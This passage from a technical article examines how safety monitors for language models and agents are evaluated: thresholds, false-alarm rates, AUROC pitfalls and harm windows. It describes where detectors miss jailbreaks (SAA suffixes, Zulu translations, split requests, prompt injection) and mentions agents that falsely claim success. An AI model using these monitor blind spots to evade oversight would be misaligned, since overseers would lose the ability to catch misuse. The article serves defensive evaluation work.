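| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 99.0% | 99.99% |

F1 falls along with precision. Accuracy rises because the benign cases that A correctly ignores soon outnumber all other cases, and by the last row a monitor that never flags anything is more accurate than A. Erbacher objects that accuracy gives these correctly ignored cases the same weight as caught attacks, even though they have no value to a security team.

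Readers should also check what a paper means by "false-alarm rate". Erbacher found published papers that use the term for the share of flags that are wrong, and others that use it for the share of attacks missed. On the test set, monitor A's "false-alarm rate" would be 1.0% by the usual definition, 5.2% if it meant the share of flags that are wrong, and 9.0% if it meant the share of attacks missed. He also found a survey that directly compared rates that the original papers had calculated in different ways.

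### Setting a threshold from benign prompts

Developers can choose a threshold without any attacks at all. They collect benign prompts, known as the calibration set, and decide on a budget, the highest false-alarm rate they will accept. They then score every prompt and set the threshold at

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in the calibration set

where α is the budget. With 1,000 benign prompts and a budget of 1%, τ is a score that only ten of the prompts exceed. With 200 prompts, only two exceed it, so one or two odd prompts can move the threshold a long way.

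The false-alarm rate on new prompts will be close to the budget if they are exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means that shuffling the two together would not change the statistics. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies a more careful version of this method to email filters. It can limit how often legitimate messages trigger an action, but only under exchangeability, and it does not guarantee that the filter catches anything. Exchangeability is hard to achieve. In the paper's data, a simple classifier correctly identified which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time, so a threshold set on one collection might not suit another.

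### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well thresholds carry over to real users' prompts. They used four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), 12 families of jailbreak and five detectors. Four of the detectors read the model's internal activity:

- **MTK** keeps a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer of the model, it sorts the references by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records how far down the list the nearest benign ones come. It has learned which sequences of ranks are normal for benign prompts and flags unusual ones, so it is an anomaly monitor.
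- **GradSafe** compares the gradients a prompt produces (how the model's weights would change if it trained on a compliant reply) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- **HiddenDetect** measures how closely the hidden states match a direction associated with refusals.
- **A linear probe**, trained on MTK's 1,600 references, classifies the hidden states directly.

The fifth, windowed perplexity, uses only the text. It flags prompts with passages to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as near-gibberish.

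Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who developed MTK, reported in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that it detected 95% of attacks, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They had set the threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues obtained similar results on Dolly, detecting 92.9% of one attack family with a false-alarm rate near 5%. They then applied the Dolly thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. The table shows the resulting false-alarm rates, which should all have been 5%.

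| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly raise the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the figures are higher. The size of the calibration set was not the main problem either, because MTK had a lower false-alarm rate when the team calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat than when they used the Dolly threshold. On WildChat, the Dolly thresholds also produced false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

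MTK and the probe exceeded the budget partly because 300 of their 800 benign references came from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts resembled those references and got low scores, which led to a low threshold. GradSafe and windowed perplexity did not have this overlap and still exceeded the budget on all four models, so ordinary differences between curated and real prompts must matter too. MTK's 2% false-alarm rate on dangerous-sounding prompts may also be low because of overlap, since a quarter of its benign references came from the collection that Zhang and colleagues used for that test.

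The low threshold had also inflated detection. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the 12 families when the threshold was set on Dolly. Setting it on ToxicChat instead lowered false alarms to 5.4% and detection to 57.0%. Zhang and colleagues used ToxicChat prompts in their main evaluation, but their released code does not include the procedure for setting the threshold there, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not repeat it exactly.

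Real users' prompts are a better basis for a threshold, but the false-alarm rate may still differ between collections. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used thresholds that flagged 1% of benign WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real conversations. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a threshold from one benchmark did much worse, flagging all 120 harmless conversations in a sample of real chats. False-alarm rates also depend on the topic of the harmless prompts. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), detectors that rarely blocked the harmless prompts in one benchmark often blocked legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

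A company can avoid most of this by calibrating on its own traffic, as a few large developers can. It doesn't need to label every conversation. If 0.01% of the traffic is misuse, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic will flag about 1% of the harmless part. If attackers sent 0.5% of the traffic and all their prompts scored highly, a threshold set the same way would flag only about 0.5% of harmless conversations. Harmless users would not face more false alarms, but the monitor would be less sensitive than its developers intended.

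### High AUROC with almost no detection

One of the 12 attack families, SAA, wraps a harmful request in a fixed template and adds a string of characters chosen to make the model comply. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, which most readers would consider good, but MTK caught only 0.2% of the attacks when its threshold was set to give 5% false alarms on ToxicChat.

AUROC averages detection over all possible false-alarm rates, most of which no operator would accept, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a strict threshold, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.9. Suppose that all the SAA attacks have nearly the same score and that exactly 8.2% of benign prompts score higher. The ROC curve then stays at zero detection until the false-alarm rate reaches 8.2%, where it rises almost vertically to 100% and stays there. The area under this curve is 1 − 0.082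 = 0.918, but the monitor catches nothing at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

A monitor can have an AUROC as high as 1 − α and still catch no attacks at a false-alarm budget of α, so at a 1% budget it could have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch none. Scores are not usually bunched tightly enough for this to happen. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would mean detecting about 63% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is perhaps what readers assume when they see that figure.

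MTK's results for SAA on Llama-2 come close to the extreme case. The AUROC was 0.942, so the steep part of the curve should lie near a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. As the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%. A small change in the calibration prompts could therefore have moved MTK from missing most of these attacks to catching all of them, though its failure on Llama-3 was more stable.

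Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Nine still had such a family when SAA was excluded, mostly because of attacks translated into Zulu.

The gap was wider at a budget of 1%. The table gives averages over the 12 families for two of the models.

| Detector | Llama-2: AUROC | Detection at 5% | Detection at 1% | Llama-3: AUROC | Detection at 5% | Detection at 1% |
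|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

The probe's 41.6% on Llama-3 was the best result of any internal detector on any of the four models. The choice of measure also changed the ranking of the detectors. On Llama-3, MTK had the highest AUROC but came third at a 1% false-alarm budget. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity had an AUROC not far above chance, yet it caught more attacks than MTK at 1%. Windowed perplexity is nearly useless against fluent prompts, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the models because the added characters are so improbable. A buyer comparing AUROCs would have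 dismissed it, although it catches one of the types of attack that MTK detects worst.

These averages give a family of 19 prompts the same weight as a family of 500, and three of the 12 families are versions of one persuasion technique. The detection rates for individual families are therefore more informative.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found a similar disagreement between measures for prompt injection. On a new set of harmful and ordinary requests, their DeBERTa classifier had a slightly higher F1 (averaged over the two classes) than RoBERTa combined with hand-written rules, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the combination caught 45.6% of the attacks and DeBERTa caught 33.7%. They also tested LLM Guard's injection scanner, which uses the ProtectAI v2 detector. When the benign prompts contained words typical of attacks, the scanner caught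 none of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.3% of them at 5%. On a more ordinary set of injections, it caught more attacks at both rates than the best classifiers they had trained. Akinrele and Gowda read these rates off the ROC curve for each test set, which amounts to choosing the ideal threshold after seeing the results. A threshold set in advance would probably also have missed the intended false-alarm rate.

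### Reference examples and random seeds

MTK's scores depend on which prompts are in its reference bank. To measure the effect, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold for 5% false alarms each time and averaged the results over three banks.

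| Model | SAA detection: original bank | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements | Other 11 families: original bank | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

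With the new references, MTK caught every SAA attack on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but its detection of the other attack families fell by about six or seven points. On Mistral, its detection of both SAA and the other families fell. A developer who adds examples of the latest jailbreak to a detector like this should therefore retest it on all the older ones.

The original failure makes sense given how MTK works. On every model except Mistral, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references ranked ahead of their nearest benign ones than benign prompts did, so by this measure the attacks looked more benign than the benign prompts. Adding SAA-like references put malicious neighbours near the attacks, which made the attacks' ranks unusual enough to flag.

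The choice of random seed also affected the results. MTK's seed determines which references go into the bank, which attacks go into the test, and some details of the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 seeds and compared the average AUROCs. The seeds in MTK's released code ranked second for Llama-2 and first for the other three models. If the rankings for the four models are unrelated, the chance of four arbitrary seeds doing this well is less than one in a million. The team does not suggest a reason, but developers can end up with favourable seeds simply by keeping the settings that worked best during development.

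Average AUROC varied little between seeds, so the released seeds probably inflated the headline AUROCs only slightly. Detection of individual attack families varied much more. On Mistral, SAA detection was 100% with the released seed but ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds, with a median of 30.3%. The range was the same when the team changed only the reference bank, not the test prompts. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how well such a detector catches any one kind of attack.

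The study has several limits. It tested four small open language models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may process the same attacks differently. ToxicChat and WildChat are only proxies for a company's traffic, and an automatic system produced WildChat's labels. The team adapted HiddenDetect for all four models and GradSafe for three, so these detectors' low scores may partly reflect the adaptation. The team also counted an attack prompt as harmful whether or not it would have worked. None of the attackers knew about the detectors, which might therefore do worse in use, since even published jailbreaks got past every internal detector at a strict budget.

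### Passing flags to a second check

A high false-alarm rate is tolerable if each false alarm does little harm. Blocking a harmless request annoys a customer, and human review is expensive, but a company can instead have a monitor that is cheap to run pass suspicious cases to a better one. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system as a whole refuses only 0.05% of queries, so most users never notice. If both figures count the same things, the second classifier clears about 99% of what the probe sends it. This setup adds 3.5% to the cost of running the model, compared with 150% when a large classifier read every exchange.

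Kramár and colleagues tested a setup in which the probe passes only prompts with middling scores to a language model. This saves more computing, but nothing checks the prompts that the probe flags outright.

For example, suppose two monitors run on the million conversations with 100 cases of misuse. The first has a low threshold and detects 98% of the misuse with a 5% false-alarm rate, while the second detects 95% with a 0.5% false-alarm rate.

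1. The first monitor passes on 98 cases of misuse and 49,995 harmless conversations, about 5% of the traffic.
2. The second monitor flags 95% of the 98, or about 93, and 0.5% of the 49,995, or about 250.
3. The pair therefore has a detection rate of 93.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.025% and a precision of 93/343, or 27%.

The second monitor alone would have had to read all the traffic and would have raised about 5,000 false alarms, with a precision of 1.9%. A person checking 12 flags an hour could review the pair's 343 flags in about 29 hours, but would need more than 4,000 hours to check everything the first monitor passed on. Setting the first monitor's threshold this low therefore makes sense only when the second check is automatic.

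The calculation multiplies the two monitors' rates, which assumes that their errors are independent, so that the second monitor is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first has flagged it. This is optimistic, because a nurse's question about lethal doses might set off both monitors for the same reason. If the second monitor flagged 5% of the harmless conversations it received instead of 0.5%, there would be about 2,500 false alarms and the precision would fall to 3.6%. In the worst case, the first monitor flags every harmless conversation that the second would flag. The pair then raises as many false alarms as the second monitor would alone, and the first monitor saves only computing time.

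The detection rate depends much less on the assumption. The first monitor misses two of the 100 cases of misuse and the second would miss five, so the pair catches between 93 and 95, depending on how many of those misses overlap. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by testing the second monitor on the cases the first one forwards to it.

The second monitor can't catch an attack that the first has cleared. With MTK as the first stage on Llama-3 at a 5% budget, 99.8% of the SAA attacks would not have reached the second monitor. A threshold that sends slightly more harmless prompts to the second monitor sometimes solves this. On Llama-2, raising that share from 5.4% to 7.6% would have sent every SAA attack to the second monitor instead of about one in nine.

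## Testing monitors on long agent runs and anomalies

The false-alarm rates so far mostly come from single prompts or short conversations. An agent may produce hundreds of messages in one run, so a monitor that checks each message has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. It also has to flag a real problem early enough for someone to stop the agent. A test set of isolated prompts doesn't measure how often a monitor raises false alarms over a whole run or how early it flags a real problem.

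### False alarms over a whole run

If a monitor wrongly flags a share F of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run with n checks is

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

If a monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per message and checks 50 messages in a run, it would raise a false alarm in 4.9% of runs. Monitor A, at 1% per message, would interrupt 39.5% of such runs. Keeping false alarms to 1% of these runs would require a rate of about 0.02% per message.

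Real errors tend to cluster. An agent that is reading a security manual may set off the monitor ten times in a row, but those ten flags add only one falsely flagged run. The same 0.1% error rate per message could therefore produce a rate per run anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, depending on how tightly the errors cluster. Instead of guessing, an evaluator can set the threshold from the highest score in each harmless run. These runs must be about as long as those the monitor will check in use, because a threshold chosen on runs of 50 messages will be too low for runs of 500. *E-valuator* (2025) limits the chance of wrongly flagging a successful run by using sequential hypothesis testing, a statistical method for checking evidence repeatedly as it arrives.

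General language models can raise false alarms on most safe runs. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested models that audit a run step by step and try to predict failure. GPT-4.1 raised an alarm on 85.8% of the safe runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68.6%. The paper's own small model, trained for the task, raised one on 2.4%. It was also better at finding the step where failing runs went wrong (59.5%, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.1).

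Longer runs also make it harder to catch trouble early. *StepShield* (2026) scores when a detector intervenes as well as whether it does. In its tests, a language model's early intervention rate fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. Showing the model more of the run helped little. Its rate was 0.59 when it saw the five preceding steps and 0.55 with all of them.

### The harm window

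Suppose an agent emails a customer list to a stranger and the monitor flags the next message. Most test sets would count this as a success, even though the flag came too late to stop the email and the list can't be recovered. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 traces to measure the delay between harm and detection. It covers prompt injection and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless.

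Each harmful trace has a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful (E) to the tool call that carries out the overall goal (X). In one trace, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords that employees send back and logs in with them. At message 67 it commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker, and it does so at message 68. The window is therefore messages 25 to 68. If t is the position of the monitor's first flag, the interval metric is

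credit = 1 if E ≤ t ≤ X, and 0 otherwise

The detection rate then splits into three parts:

detection rate = early + timed + late

where "early" is the share of harmful traces with a first flag before E, "timed" the share with one inside the window, and "late" the share with one after X. Only the timed part earns credit.

The table shows four ways of prompting the language model Gemma 4 to act as the monitor. For each, it lists the best detection and timing achievable while flagging at most 10% of harmless traces.

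| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: AUROC | Detected | Timed | Injection: AUROC | Detected | Timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message, judging the action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation, judging the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | none | none |
| Whole conversation, judging the latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
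| Quotations picked out by a first pass | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on both kinds of misuse, with AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.99. The monitor that judged the conversation's content was close to chance on injections, and no threshold brought its false alarm rate below 63%.

The labels largely explain that failure. Every injection trace contains the planted instruction, including the harmless traces, in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that flags the instruction will flag harmless and harmful traces alike. The flags on harmless traces should count as mistakes if a company wants to know whether its agent has obeyed an attacker, but not if it wants to find poisoned web pages.

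### Early flags and missed windows

No monitor in the table raised its first flag inside the window on more than half of the split-request traces. Those figures also overstate the monitors' performance, because the team chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the same traces it used for scoring. The team also set one threshold in advance, using a separate tenth of the harmless traces, and got the following results for split requests.

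| Monitor | False alarms | Early | Timed | Late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, action | 8.6% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole conversation, intent | 8.0% | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Whole conversation, latest action | 13.0% | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Selected quotations | 8.0% | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

On these traces, the monitors rarely flag too late, but they do flag too soon. Their ranking also depends on when the team chooses the thresholds. The monitor that reads the whole conversation and judges the action beat the one that reads only the latest message when the team chose thresholds afterwards, but did worse than it when the threshold was set in advance. The same reversal appeared in the average over 500 random choices of the calibration traces.

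Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the operator wants. Pramod and colleagues read 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's credentials, which they had deliberately labeled as coming before the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one was clearly spurious. Most operators would probably want to know about the phishing draft. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the timed share by 14 to 27 points for the five monitors they checked. The interval metric is therefore a good measure of how well a monitor's timing matches the labels, but it understates how often a flag would have been useful.

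A stricter test copies harmful traces up to the first harmful commitment and replaces that step with a refusal, so the agent never does anything the labels count as harmful. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces on most of the models tested, far above the 10% budget. The monitor that judged intent usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score above 8 out of 10, apparently because the agent's explanation for refusing confirmed that the user meant harm.

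Even a timely flag doesn't prevent harm if nobody acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most faults entered early, and some part of the system detected the problem in a third of the runs, but detection never led to a response that removed the fault.

### Simulated traces and a generous budget

The Gemma model used as the main monitor also wrote every agent message and tool result that Pramod and colleagues added to their borrowed starting material. Text from the same model might be unusually easy for a monitor to interpret, so the team also tested nine other models as monitors. When these models read the whole conversation and judged the latest action, they still achieved an AUROC of at least 0.90 on split requests and at least 0.81 on injections. The results are therefore less likely to depend on the writer and monitor being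 the same model, but every model read the same simulated traces.

Gemma was also given the harmful goal when it wrote the split requests, so the text could have contained hints of it. When the team regenerated 50 traces without giving Gemma the goal, one monitor's AUROC on the opening messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. The traces are still artificial in other ways. For example, the simulated agent's 25 tools include one called "create_virus", which few employers would give a real agent.

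Language models also labelled where the window starts in the split-request traces. When a second model labelled 40 of these traces, it chose the same starting message 67.5% of the time. The typical window in these traces is ten messages long, so a disagreement of one or two messages would not change most results, but it could easily reverse a small lead.

A false-alarm budget of 10% is also far too high for many uses. A company with 10,000 harmless runs a day could get up to 1,000 false alarms a day. Earlier research on controlling untrusted agents used a budget of 2%, and at that level the three main ways of prompting Gemma had no usable threshold in five of six cases. The scores run only from 1 to 10, and if 5% of harmless traces get the top score, no threshold can separate them from the worst attacks.

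### Four faults in time-series benchmarks

Engineers were monitoring servers, pumps and spacecraft for anomalies long before anyone monitored AI agents. Their data are usually time series, which are measurements repeated at regular intervals. Counting an agent's tool calls per minute, for example, turns its trace into a time series. Researchers in this field have also spent years comparing detectors on a few public datasets.

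*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examined the most popular of these benchmarks, from Yahoo, NASA, the company Numenta and a research project called OMNI, and found four faults.

Wu and Keogh found the anomalies in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86.1%) with one line of simple code. Typically the line flags any point where the value jumps by more than a set amount. They chose the best settings for each series using the correct answers, so their code is not a working detector. But a dataset this easy can't show that a complicated neural network is any better than a one-line rule.

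**Unrealistic density.** In a few of NASA's series, one long anomaly takes up more than half of the test data. Real anomalies are rare, and putting many in a test set also makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose a pump weakens over ten days and spoils a batch each night. Two detectors that each find one of the ten faults would get the same score, but finding the first could save the other batches, while finding the last could save almost nothing.

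Public anomaly test sets can have wrong labels. Numenta's record of taxi rides in New York has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that stood out as clearly, including Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found only those seven would score zero. Wu and Keogh also attribute the marathon anomaly to the clocks going back on the same day.

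Many machines run until they break, and the recording stops soon after the fault, so the anomaly is near the end. A detector that always flags the last point would have an excellent chance of being right on such data.

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four collections and released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive. They had asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none, so they assembled the series themselves. Each series has a section for training and one anomaly in the rest. Some anomalies are natural and confirmed by a second instrument, such as an irregular heartbeat that also appears on an electrocardiogram. Others are artificial but plausible. For example, the team replaced one step in a recording of a man's right foot with a step from his limping left foot.

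Every UCR series contains exactly one anomaly, so a detector only has to pick the most likely location, without determining whether there is an anomaly at all. The archive therefore does not measure false alarms on normal series, which Wu and Keogh say evaluators should test separately. Each series also tracks a single measurement, while an operator watching an agent would probably have several at once. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) reports a severe lack of reliable data with several measurements.

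### Credit for a whole segment

Bad scoring can produce misleading results even on a good dataset. For years, most papers on time series anomaly detection used point adjustment, which treats an entire anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags any point in it. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the reasoning is that one alarm is enough to make an operator look, and the operator can then see the rest of the anomaly.

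Random flags also benefit. In a series of 10,000 points that includes five 100-point segments, a monitor that flags 1% of points at random has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of hitting any given segment at least once.

| Average for random flags on 1% of points | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous points counted as found | 5 of 500 | 317 of 500 |
| Normal points flagged | 95 | 95 |
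| Precision | 5% | 77% |
| Detection rate | 1% | 63% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The adjustment multiplies the number of correct flags by more than 60 and leaves the number of false flags unchanged. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) showed that random scores could look state-of-the-art under this rule, so rankings based on it can mislead. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that Kim and colleagues' random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most of the datasets and the lowest F1 without adjustment. In the version published in 2022, Kim and colleagues also report that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment, so the scoring rule was not the only problem.

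Tests on agent traces give similar credit when they count a run as caught if the monitor flagged any one of its messages. Random flagging scores no better than chance when harmful and harmless runs are equally long, because false alarms rise at the same rate as detections. But if harmful runs have 100 messages and harmless ones 50, randomly flagging 1% of messages would catch 63% of the harmful runs with a false-alarm rate of 39%. Evaluators should therefore match the lengths of harmful and harmless runs. Some of Pramod and colleagues' harmful traces contain extra harmless requests that their benign traces lack, though the monitors' AUROCs hardly changed when the team tested those longer traces alone.

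### Replacements for point adjustment

Researchers have proposed several stricter measures:

- **PA%K** credits the whole segment only if the detector flags at least K% of it.
- **Delay limits** count an anomaly as found only if the first flag comes within a set number of steps of its start. This is close in spirit to the harm window.
- **Range-based precision and recall** take account of how much of each anomaly the flags cover.
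- **Affiliation** measures how near in time the flags are to the anomalies, so a near miss earns some credit.
- **VUS** (volume under the surface) adds a margin around each anomaly and averages the area under a curve over many widths of that margin. One version uses the ROC curve, and another uses the curve of precision against detection rate.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested such measures with detectors that had no skill, such as ones that output random numbers. It compared them with six real detectors on the 250 series of the UCR archive and counted how often a skill-free detector reached 90% of the best real score. It also varied the number of attempts, since a researcher may try many random seeds and report the best result.

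| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS, ROC version | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS, precision version | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |

All of the replacements are much harder to fool than point adjustment in a single attempt, but affiliation and the ROC version fail when many attempts are allowed. Each series has only one anomaly, so its ROC area depends on where that one segment falls in the random ranking and can be high by luck. The precision of random flags stays close to the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34% in this archive, whatever the seed. The six real detectors are fairly simple, and better ones would have been harder for random numbers to match.

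Scores on the precision version are hard to compare across datasets, because precision depends on how common anomalies are.

Researchers still don't agree on how to measure the performance of anomaly detectors. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that Numenta's scoring rule gives random predictions fairly high scores, and recommends regularly running random detectors as a check. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* argues that flawed evaluation has left it unclear which methods are best, and proposes properties that good metrics should satisfy. Developers of monitors for AI agents can run the same random-detector check with almost no extra work.

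### Public tests for abnormal behaviour by AI systems

Few public tests of anomaly monitors for AI exist, and the monitors in them learn from very different examples of "normal". The MTK detector, which compares hidden states with a bank of reference prompts, learned from benign prompts. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) instead tried to detect a model that reaches its answers in an abnormal way, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

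Two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were trained to have a hidden quirk. If a question mentioned someone with a name from one group, such as Alice, the model answered as well as it could. If the name came from another group, such as Bob, the model answered using a faulty rule of thumb.

1. Take the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice-like names only. These define normal.
2. Record the model's hidden states on those questions and fit a detector to them.
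3. Give the model the hardest quarter of the questions, with new names of both kinds.
4. Score each question by how far its hidden state lies from normal, and calculate the AUROC for telling the Bob questions from the Alice ones.

One of the simplest scores is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where x is the new hidden state, μ is the average of the normal ones and Σ describes how they vary. A departure counts for more in a direction where normal hidden states hardly vary. This score had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

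Scores varied widely between subjects. Averaged over all the detectors, the score on Llama was about 0.89 or higher for every kind of arithmetic, but 0.53 for judging whether a text was positive or negative and 0.49 for questions about city populations. On Mistral, the average for the population questions was 0.91. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best detector and layer for a given task often did much better than the average, but picking them requires labelled anomalies, which the developer of an anomaly monitor is not supposed to have.

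Accidental clues affected this benchmark too. In an earlier version, every normal question used the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. Detection became harder on most tasks when the benchmark used 16 names of each kind. On a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Every hard question was therefore unusual, whichever name it used, and Mistral's average AUROC on this set was 0.52.

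The detectors separated Bob's questions from Alice's about equally well whether or not the two would have given the same answer. The labels in this test mark abnormality, so a flag on a correct answer counts as a success. Johnston and colleagues report only AUROC, not false alarms at a threshold set on the easy questions. They call for benchmarks closer to real tasks.

Other tests look for particular faults in agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but has not. The labels come from checking the simulated environment, for instance whether a booking exists, rather than from judging the trace. Simple classifiers that count words reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on two collections totalling about 11,800 traces. For the same amount of human review, they found four to eight times as many false successes as the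 best language-model judge. However, a classifier trained to find one known fault is closer to a misuse monitor than to an anomaly monitor, which learns what is normal. None of these tests measures whether a monitor given several months of one company's ordinary traces can find what has changed.

### When a new model version changes what is normal

Such a test would also have to allow for updates to the agent's model. Suppose a coding agent makes an average of 20 tool calls per run, with a standard deviation of 5, and the monitor flags any run with more than 35. If the counts follow a bell curve, the monitor will flag about 0.1% of normal runs. Then a new version of the model checks its work more carefully and averages 30 calls, with the same standard deviation. The monitor will now flag about 16% of normal runs, even though the agent has become more reliable.

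Monitors that read hidden states are even more fragile. Training a new version changes the numbers that the model computes for the same text, so the old average μ and spread Σ may no longer describe normal activity, even if every reply stays the same. Ordinary updates have already caused a milder form of this problem by shifting the false-alarm rates of frozen probes. Changing the model family can matter even more, as Llama and Mistral differed widely on the population questions after the same kind of training.

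One remedy is to refit the monitor on traces from the new version, but if that version has picked up a bad habit, such as reading files it doesn't need, the monitor will learn to treat the habit as normal. The old profile would have flagged the habit along with thousands of harmless changes, so someone would have to read a sample of the flags to tell them apart.

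## An evaluation protocol for misuse and anomaly monitors

A company choosing between two monitors can resolve many of these doubts with a series of tests, starting with cheap checks of public data and ending with expensive trials on its own traffic. In the example below, a company chooses between misuse monitors A and B. The company and all figures are fictional.

### The decision and the false-alarm budget

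The company's chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a day. The company's reviewers have a total of 20 hours a day to check flags. At 12 flags an hour, the estimate Erbacher used, they can check 240 a day. The company reserves 40 of those for real misuse, which leaves room for 200 false alarms a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

This calculation takes an afternoon and already changes the comparison between A and B. They scored 91% and 88% at thresholds that flagged 1% of benign prompts. On this company's traffic, either threshold would produce 2,000 false alarms a day, which would take 167 hours to read, so the company could not use either monitor at the threshold used for its published score.

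The company also decides in advance how it will choose. A costs more than B, so the company will buy A only if A catches at least five percentage points more misuse than B at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A conversation counts as misuse if the user asks for something harmful, whether or not the chatbot complies.

### Labels, duplicates and accidental clues

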